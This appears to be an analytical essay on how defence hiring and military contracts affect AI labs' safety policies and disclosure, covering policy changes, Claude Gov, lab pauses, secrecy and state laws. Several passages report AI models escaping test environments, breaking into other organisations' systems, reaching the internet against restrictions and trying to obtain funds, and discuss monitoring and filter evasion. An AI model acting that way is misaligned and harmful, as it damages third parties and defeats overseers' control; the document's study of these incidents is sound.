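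Parts of the Navy network would look bad in almost any other industry. Two retired admirals from Rickover's programme chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in succession from 1984 to 1991. Other veterans ran power companies, and at some plants they made up more than half of the control-room operators. Inspectors, regulators and the people they inspected had often trained in the same place. Pate gives an example of the influence these ties could have. In 1989, shortly before INPO was due to help launch an international association of nuclear operators in Moscow, a senior official at the Department of Energy ordered it to stop. Pate reached the energy secretary, James Watkins, at home that Saturday. Watkins was another retired admiral from the programme and had once held the same post under Rickover as Pate. By mid-morning on Monday, Watkins had signed a letter withdrawing the order.

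Pate presents this as a success, and the association probably did improve safety abroad. But a regulator's former colleague got a decision reversed over a weekend, and critics would have called that regulatory capture if it had been done for a power company's profits.

INPO also needed outside help. It had repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, without getting enough change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down, which INPO had no power to do. INPO and the regulator still both missed the damage at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

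The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed a body like INPO for the oil industry. According to Petroleum News, the commission thought self-policing works best in technically complex industries where a lot of revenue depends on safety, but it warned that businesses have a very mixed record of regulating themselves and still need government oversight. *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission's chapter on changing the industry's culture, identifies commitment at the top of each company as the critical element. In the nuclear industry, many leaders were former submariners.

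### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

In August 1997, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, a maker of fighter jets and missiles with a shrinking airliner business. Boeing was formally the buyer, but McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. Many former employees and journalists say that Stonecipher's people replaced an engineering culture with a cost-cutting one, and that this led to the two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

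The critics' best evidence comes from Stonecipher, who told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that it would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He also had the authority to do it. McDonnell Douglas's record offers the critics some support too. In 1972 a faulty cargo door blew off one of its DC-10 airliners in flight, and the company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settled for a voluntary fix instead of a mandatory one. Two years later the same fault brought down a DC-10 near Paris and killed everyone on board.

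Official inquiries confirm that Boeing had serious problems with safety culture but don't attribute them to the merger. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the crashes (2020) grouped its findings under five themes: pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. One of the design faults was flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single bad sensor.

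In 2024 an expert panel that Congress had required the FAA to set up found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. After a door plug came off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board (2025) blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA. None of the three inquiries set out to test whether the merger was to blame, so its absence from their reports is only weak evidence against the critics.

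The dates are a bigger problem for the critics. Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX in 2011, fourteen years after the merger, when American Airlines, a loyal customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. A company with Boeing's old culture would have faced the same pressure to update an existing plane quickly instead of designing a new one. The FAA had also changed its system in 2005 to let manufacturers choose which of their own employees would approve designs on its behalf. That would have weakened the outside check on Boeing whoever ran the company.

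"Defence culture" is also a poor description of what Stonecipher brought. He had spent most of his career at General Electric, which was known for strict financial targets, and two later Boeing chief executives, James McNerney and David Calhoun, came from there too. Dennis Muilenburg, who was in charge during both crashes, had run Boeing's defence business but had worked at Boeing since he was an intern. Phil Condit, the chief executive who agreed to the merger, was a Boeing engineer. The emphasis on costs and shareholders may owe more to General Electric and American management fashion than to defence work.

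The people who came to Boeing from McDonnell Douglas did not all push for the same changes. In 2001 one of them, the engineer John Hart-Smith, warned in an internal paper that outsourcing too much work would damage the company. He was drawing partly on what he had seen happen with the DC-10. He had no authority over the decision, and Boeing went on to outsource much of its next new airliner, the 787, which arrived more than three years late.

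The clearest misconduct by a McDonnell Douglas veteran at Boeing was a revolving-door offence. Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, discussed a job at Boeing with Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official, while she was negotiating with the company over a large order for tanker aircraft. Druyun later admitted favouring the company. Both went to prison, and Boeing's chief executive, Phil Condit, resigned in December 2003. The case harmed government procurement rather than airliner safety, but it shows that favours to a future employer can be quite explicit.

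The merger probably shifted power from engineers to financial managers, since Stonecipher wanted that. It may well have made Boeing worse at handling later pressures. But there is little evidence that it caused the crashes, and even less that defence experience did.

### What separates the two cases

Authority increases whatever effect newcomers have. Both groups had a lot of it, so it doesn't explain on its own why one case turned out well. The former submariners could set INPO's standards because they held most of its senior posts, whereas Hart-Smith could only write a paper. For the same reason, the jobs that defence hires hold at a lab are a better guide to their effect than the number of hires.

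The newcomers' previous discipline seems to matter more than whether it was military. Rickover's officers had learned to run reactors without accidents, whereas Stonecipher had learned to make companies profitable. Defence-AI firms employ people of both kinds, so their engineers shouldn't be judged simply on having worked in defence. A test engineer who has worked on weapons that must not fire by mistake has something in common with Rickover's officers, but a forward-deployed engineer who has spent years delivering software within weeks has less.

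INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, whereas the FAA had handed part of its checking at Boeing to Boeing's own employees. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the outside check and how much from the newcomers' training. Both cases are also famous, and a less dramatic mixture of defence and civilian staff would probably not have led to an inquiry or become a well-known story. Unlike good recruitment, though, an outside check can still work when a company has misjudged the people it hired.

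A military customer is a poor substitute for such a check. The Pentagon may test a model thoroughly before using it, and engineers from defence-AI firms may know how to pass those tests. But the Pentagon will mainly want to know whether the model works for its own purposes. It has less reason to ask whether the lab should release the same model to the public, and a reason to avoid that question if it wants the model soon.

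## Judging whether safety practice has changed

An assessor needs to know whether a lab's safety practice changed before asking whether defence hires changed it. This doesn't require information about staff. The assessor picks a date, such as the day the lab hired a security chief or won a military contract, and compares what the lab promised and did in the year or so before and after.

| What to compare | Evidence of loosening | Weak evidence |
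|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The lab allows a use it used to forbid | Shorter or clearer wording |
| Limits that trigger action | A test result that once obliged the lab to act no longer does | A new name for the same limit |
| Tests before release | The lab stops testing for a danger its models could still pose | A harder test replaces one that every model passes |
| Delays | The lab releases a model with a problem that would once have held it back | A gap between releases with no stated reason |
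| Models for government | The model helps with harmful requests that the public version refuses | The model reads secret documents that the public version won't read |

The assessor should work from archived texts, because labs replace old policies with new ones. Anthropic keeps its earlier safety frameworks online, but the Internet Archive is the best source for many usage policies. The assessor shouldn't rely on a company's own summary of a change. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the revision of 10 January 2024 as making the policy clearer and more specific to each service, but doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped its ban on military use that day.

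To tell whether a safety policy has been loosened or only reworded, it helps to look for a request, a customer or a test result that the old and new texts would treat differently. Sometimes there is none. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, flagged two sentences in OpenAI's usage policy as modified between June and July 2026, but only the punctuation had changed.

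Amending a footnote can change what a safety policy requires. In May 2025 Anthropic amended one in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its safety framework. The policy's stricter security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled engineer from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its list of policy versions. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of ordinary users. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it first applied it.

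Loosening a safety rule doesn't always make it worse. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It also admitted that its latest round had been three days late. The change could have improved the tests, reduced the testers' workload, or both.

### Rules for military customers

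Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version kept a ban on developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. This loosened the policy, because an army could now use ChatGPT to process procurement orders, for example, which the old wording seemed to rule out. OpenAI's spokesperson first said the aim was simpler principles, but later added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

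It is less clear how much changed in practice. The year before, OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban, and military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

OpenAI's current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, still bans developing or using weapons. Customers also need OpenAI's approval for national security, intelligence or police work. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) required human review of high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas. The current policy is stricter and extends this to "actions", which matters more now that models can carry out tasks themselves. But OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions, sometimes under separate written terms, so a military customer and a member of the public could face quite different rules under the same published policy.

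In November 2024, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use of Llama, its downloadable model, for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. It left the ban in the written rules, so comparing policy texts would not reveal the change. An assessor therefore has to read company announcements as well as policies. The exception clearly loosened the rules, although Meta had little power to enforce them on anyone who had already downloaded the model.

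Google's 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list and promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. On the same day, Google DeepMind published a revised safety framework with more detailed security recommendations and a new section on models that deceive their overseers. Google therefore relaxed its rules on applications while tightening those on dangerous capabilities, so an assessor who read only one document would get the wrong impression.

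### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment. Suppose Anthropic believes a new model is so capable that a lab should be able to stop state-backed hackers from stealing it, but can't yet do so itself. Anthropic would have had to pause under Version 2.2, but Version 3.0 allows it to continue and explain its reasoning in a published Risk Report.

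This loosens the policy, but less than it appears to. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". From 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The old policy started from strong future safeguards that Anthropic might relax, while the new one starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

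Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. It did remove nuclear and radiological risks from the framework without explaining why. It also made the framework stricter by promising a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use, with outside review in certain circumstances. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because they thought the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals would make Anthropic more transparent.

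Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the stronger safeguards were impossible for any company to provide alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023.

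None of these reasons concerns military customers. In the same month that Anthropic was loosening its commitments on dangerous capabilities, it was refusing the Pentagon's terms to defend its limits on military use. A single score for "safety practice" would hide both facts.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so the result also depends on which versions are compared. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Version 3.4 restricted complete Risk Reports, previously open to all staff with regular clearance, to a group of at least 200, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest. Someone who compared only version 2.2 with version 3.4 would miss that one of these later changes expanded scrutiny while the other reduced it.

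The assessor should distinguish voluntary frameworks from documents that the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules. A new commitment there may reflect a new law more than greater caution at the lab, and the lab can't drop it as easily as a voluntary one.

### Claude Gov

On 6 June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of models it had built for American national security agencies using their feedback. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says the models refuse less when working with classified information but went through the same safety testing as all Claude models.

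A model can refuse fewer requests without being held to a lower safety standard. Developers have good reason to make a public chatbot cautious with a document marked "secret", since the person who uploaded it may have no right to it. But an intelligence analyst reads such documents all day and can't use a model that refuses to process them.

However, two models can get different results on the same test, and the announcement gives no results for Claude Gov. Anthropic could also have used a different pass mark.

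A better check would use three sets of requests: ordinary work on classified documents, harmful requests, and the same harmful requests with classification markings added. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the public Claude refuses 60 of 100 ordinary classified tasks and Claude Gov refuses 5. That would make Claude Gov more useful and probably no more dangerous. Now suppose both models refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests, but Claude Gov refuses only 80 once the tester marks them "secret". Adding the marking would then make Claude Gov more likely to comply with harmful requests, and its safety would have got worse.

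Most outsiders can't run this check, because only people working in classified environments have access to the models. The agencies could, but they have more reason to look for refusals that obstruct their work than for cases where the model should have refused and didn't. The Pentagon had asked for "minimal refusal rates" in its own AI tools. So while there is good evidence that Anthropic adapted its model for a government customer, there is only Anthropic's word that doing so didn't make the model less safe.

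### Meta and xAI before and after their deals

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, four months before it bought its stake in Scale AI. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It committed Meta to holding back models it judged high-risk and to halting work on any it judged critical until it had reduced the danger. In April 2026 Meta introduced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also deals with loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. Meta's published commitments cover more dangers than before the deal, but this doesn't show that the limits are stricter.

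There is less evidence about Meta's conduct. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system over the internet. *OpenAI tightens controls*, a news report from that month, attributes this to an independent testing company's misconfigured setup. Meta evidently had outsiders test the model before release, which is good practice, but the testing did harm.

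xAI had a weak record before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. It published a draft risk framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report, which followed in August. Another late report after the merger would therefore be no evidence that SpaceX had made things worse. Reports that appeared on the day of release would be an improvement.

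### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI took some of the clearest steps toward stricter safety practice in 2026, after its own precautions had failed. In July, models it was testing without their usual guardrails escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, Astra, after finding that it might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

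OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It had also extended automated monitoring to more of its training and testing, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

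These measures didn't prevent another escape. In September an AI agent that was supposed to have no internet access during training reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. The company had left a few connections open for jobs such as logging, and its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

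By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

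Pauses and monitoring take up a lab's time and computing power, so they are better evidence of a change in practice than a new policy document. Their main weakness is that OpenAI decides when they are sufficient. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the condition for resuming work on a "Critical" model is circular. Work can restart once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI has never published that standard.

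Delays are also hard to compare between labs. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevent behaviour that might require such a pause. If so, the lab that paused had the bigger problem, and counting pauses as a sign of safety would favour it. But Anthropic has since disclosed that its own models took unsanctioned actions on other organisations' websites, so the absence of a pause there isn't reassuring either. A fairer comparison would look at how the two labs responded to similar incidents, and whether each had set its conditions for resuming before it paused.

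### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened thresholds

All of these comparisons measure a lab against its own past, but a lab could become stricter every year and still fall far below what other dangerous industries require. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is roughly the situation. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Khlaaf is a safety engineer.

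The argument starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr gave experts the job of estimating how large a risk is, and society, through its elected representatives and regulators, the job of deciding how much of it to accept. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can work backwards from such a limit to set a target for each part of a system.

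One scale for these targets is the Safety Integrity Level, which rates how reliably a safety function works when needed. At the lowest level, the function may fail up to 10% of the time, and at the highest, up to 0.01%. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 trials without a failure for the lowest level and about 30,000 for the highest.

AI labs have no limit of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the labs instead make their own promises that their models won't cause a "catastrophe", without defining or quantifying the word. The labs also borrow terms from safety engineering and change their meaning. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a limit set by somebody else, for one use in one setting. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to help set the target. Officials who recognise the term may then wrongly believe that a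 model meets military standards. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that weaker standards could then spread through the armed forces and into civilian infrastructure.

OpenAI's newer safety cases partly address this objection because each covers a particular model at a particular stage, which is closer to the traditional method than a general verdict on the model would be. But OpenAI still chooses the acceptable level of risk, and hasn't published it as a number.

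The paper is weaker on the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, which it treats as largely speculative. OpenAI's models have since broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The engineering scale also fits deliberate misuse badly, because a shutdown valve's failure rate doesn't depend on what anyone wants, whereas a person seeking weapons advice from a model can keep rephrasing the question until a filter misses it.

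Khlaaf and Myers West blame AI technologists for lowering military standards, so their paper gives little support to critics of defence hiring, who worry that defence engineers will lower standards at the labs. If the paper is right, a lab might benefit from hiring people who know the older military rules.

### What defence engineers would bring

Under MIL-STD-882, the main American military standard for system safety, engineers should remove a hazard from the design if they can, and rely on warnings and training only as a last resort. They grade each remaining hazard by how bad and how likely an accident would be. A fault that could kill someone and is likely to happen at some point in a system's life counts as a high risk. Only a senior procurement official can accept such a risk, and only after a representative of the system's users formally agrees. Software that controls something dangerous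 without a human in between needs the most rigorous checks.

Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again, after realistic testing, before use. Military lawyers must check that a new weapon is lawful.

A lab that adopted these habits would have a named person responsible for each serious risk and someone representing the people exposed to it. The frontier labs' frameworks rarely require this. But the military system also has weaknesses. The official who accepts a risk usually also wants the weapon, and senior officials can waive the directive's reviews when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon's current leadership has said it wants to take more risk in procurement.

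Engineers from defence-AI firms may not know these rules either. An Anduril engineer who has worked on an armed drone has probably had to follow them, while a Palantir engineer who connects databases may never have needed to. Even the Pentagon hasn't always applied its traditional methods to AI. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Task Force Lima, the generative AI group whose creation Joseph Larson oversaw, for testing models' general capabilities instead of their safety in particular military uses.

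Labs have shown more interest in expertise in weapons than in weapons safety. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release in 2023, including specialists in biological risk and international security. In March 2026 the BBC reported that Anthropic was advertising for an expert on chemical weapons and explosives to help prevent misuse of its models. Anthropic has also worked with the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons on a filter for conversations about building them. In early tests on artificial conversations, the filter caught about 95% of the harmful ones. A safety function that failed 5% of the time would qualify only for the lowest integrity level, although labs have other protections and missing one conversation is less serious than a nuclear accident.

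This is the best evidence that weapons experts can make a lab's testing stricter, since few others would know which answers are dangerous. Most of it concerns government and academic specialists, though, not engineers from Palantir or Anduril. Having such experts also doesn't ensure that a lab keeps a danger in its framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) listed nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research rather than as dangers with formal thresholds. Anthropic removed them from its framework ten months later, about half a year after announcing the nuclear filter.

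## Judging whether disclosure has changed

Nearly all the evidence about a lab's safety practice comes from the lab itself. If a lab stops publishing its worst test results, it will look safer without being safer, so an assessor has to judge disclosure separately. The same before-and-after comparison works, but it is harder than with policies because labs rarely explain why they leave information out. Classified work is one reason for a lab to say less, but labs already withheld a lot before they did any.

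### What a clearance obliges

A security clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but doesn't entitle them to see any particular one. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that whoever holds the information has decided they need it for official work. Two cleared engineers at the same lab may therefore not be allowed to tell each other what they are working on.

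The duty of secrecy normally lasts for life, and breaking it can be a crime. People who have had access to intelligence material generally must also show the government anything they write on related subjects before publishing it, even years after leaving the job. An engineer who moves from Palantir to OpenAI keeps these duties whether or not the new job involves classified work.

Classified work takes place on separate networks, often in rooms where phones are banned. An engineer there who notices a model confusing two people with similar names in an intelligence report can't send the report to the lab's safety team. The engineer may be able to describe the fault in general terms or reproduce it with invented documents, but only after checking, perhaps with a government reviewer, that this reveals nothing classified. The lab can help by agreeing on a procedure with the customer in advance,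 because without one the engineer's safest course is to say nothing.

Getting clearances for more of the lab's staff would help, but slowly. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts the average processing time at 243 days, or up to a year for the highest levels with a polygraph, and the number of Americans with active clearances at about 4.2 million. These figures come from a personal blog, so they are only rough. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and the big labs employ many foreign nationals, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Some of the people best able to diagnose a failure may therefore never get to see it.

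### Classification, espionage and commercial interest

A lab may also withhold information to protect itself from spies or to protect its business. From outside, withholding for either reason looks much like classification, but it differs in who could authorise disclosure.

| Cause of silence | Who can end it | What the lab can usually still disclose | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government | How it tested the model before handing it over | Even a trusted outside reviewer can't see the material without a clearance |
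| Protection against espionage | The lab | Test results, without details that would help a thief | The limits cover model weights, code and buildings |
| Commercial interest | The lab | Almost anything, at some cost to itself | The gaps cover methods that competitors could copy, or embarrassing results |

It helps to ask whether the lab could show the information to a reviewer in confidence. A confidentiality agreement often resolves a commercial concern, but it can't override classification. The stated reason for withholding the information may also be false. The executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify something to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can seldom check whether officials have obeyed.

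OpenAI retreated from open publishing while it still banned military use of its models. When it was founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish. According to Dubach's timeline, it withheld part of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and did not disclose GPT-4's architecture in 2023. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out technical details. Bob McGrew, who had come from Palantir, worked in research at OpenAI throughout those years and may have favoured secrecy. But Anthropic, which has no widely reported executives from Palantir, has never released a Claude model openly, so commercial interest seems the simpler explanation.

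### Restricted offices and internal-risk teams

Some of the labs' internal rules closely resemble those for classified work. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that colleagues were authorised before discussing the project in the office, according to El Español's *La paranoia de OpenAI crece mientras le roban ingenieros y amenazan espías* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. OpenAI calls this "information tenting" (Wilkins, *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*). The company also introduced fingerprint scanners and kept its most important technology on isolated systems.

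These rules date from at least the summer of 2024, before Dane Stuckey, the security chief OpenAI hired from Palantir, joined the company. He arrived that October, after OpenAI had released a preview of o1. Paul Nakasone, who joined the board that June, may have had some influence, although board members don't usually set workplace rules. El Español reports that the safeguards became more important after the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accused of copying its models.

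The Financial Times described further restrictions in November 2026. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI now has "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has "internal risk" recruits and says it also has strict personnel vetting and access controls. In its stock-market filing, it warns that people seek jobs there under false identities and that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees.

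A lab could adopt any of these measures without a military contract. Closing a building to outsiders guards against Chinese spies, but also against a colleague who is about to leave for a competitor. Revelio Labs told Reuters that explicit counter-intelligence roles had appeared at frontier AI firms only in the last couple of years (The Straits Times' *Help wanted*). The labs' military work grew over the same period, so the timing alone can't show whether it led to the hiring.

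The threat is real, and some of the demand for secrecy at OpenAI came from worried employees. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had complained to executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Two months later, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty.

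More secrecy can be a sign that a lab has started taking a danger seriously. Whether it also weakens disclosure depends on who still has access to the restricted work. An assessor could ask whether the safety team has automatic access to every restricted project or has to request it from the people running the project. The assessor could also ask whether the same staff investigate leaks and handle safety complaints. If they do, an employee with a complaint might expect to be investigated rather than helped.

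### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Anthropic's usage policies forbade using Claude to support violence, design weapons or carry out surveillance.

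An Anthropic spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying the company could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation, "classified or otherwise" (Mint's *Anthropic's military test?*). The spokesperson added that all customers had to comply with the company's policies and that it worked closely with partners to make sure they did. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that a federal court ruling in September confirmed Claude was involved, but its source is a White House correspondent's post on X. What Claude did in the operation remains secret.

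Anthropic staff reportedly asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in an operation. Who asked, how they worded the question and how Palantir replied are much less well documented than the raid itself. The wording matters because a routine compliance question is different from a complaint. In either case, staff probably wouldn't have needed to ask if Anthropic's own systems had shown them the answer. At most, the exchange shows that Anthropic depended on Palantir to learn how a customer had used its model, not that Palantir refused to tell it.

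The evidence of this ignorance is firmer for Iran. On 28 February a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told Bloomberg he didn't know what role Claude had played. "Cannot comment" had left open whether Anthropic knew what happened in Venezuela, but Amodei's answer about Minab made clear that he, at least, did not know.

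Amodei also said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. He could make that judgement about a type of use without knowing what Claude recommended in this case, if anything, or how carefully somebody checked it, but he would need to know both to judge the case itself. The Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half, with the help of a platform that runs Claude. Many people would have worked on the targets at once, and planners may have chosen some well in advance, so the average doesn't prove that the checks were hasty, but Anthropic had no public way to show that they were careful.

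Anthropic could do much more when the records were its own. After learning that Claude might have broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and published them in July 2026. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

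The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, still complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the incidents, including how a model had tried to obtain funds. But the office knew enough about the incidents to ask. When the use is classified, the government probably holds the records, nobody at the lab can search them freely, and the public might never learn that an incident had occurred.

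### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the full text for five years. An assessor can use these stated reasons, since a lab that cites trade secrets can't easily claim later that the Pentagon made it withhold the material.

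SB 53 covers military use much less fully. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Even if Claude had contributed to the Minab strike, SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The law is mainly about models that help make weapons of mass destruction, act without meaningful human oversight or escape their developer's control, and a person reportedly made the final decision in Iran. Reporting also depends on the lab knowing about the incident.

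SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. However, the law doesn't permit anyone to show state officials classified material. An employee with a concern about a classified deployment would have to use federal channels, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee, and make sure that whoever received the details had the right clearance. Defence hires could improve disclosure here, because an engineer from Palantir or Anduril may be more likely to know about these channels than somebody who has spent a career at software start-ups.

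New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers many of the same subjects but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees there will depend mainly on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial danger to public safety.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. The critic Nathan Calvin objects that the compliance framework Anthropic later wrote alongside its own safety policy has no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. The dispute is about ordinary company practice and doesn't involve military customers.

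### What Anthropic withheld from the public but showed METR

In August 2026 Anthropic judged in a Risk Report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR, using the company's internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

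The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the METR reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The section they reviewed was mainly about Anthropic's own use of its models, so military secrecy is an unlikely reason for the omissions.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. So the public learned that the monitoring looked weaker from the inside, although not exactly why.

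METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had a different outcome. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

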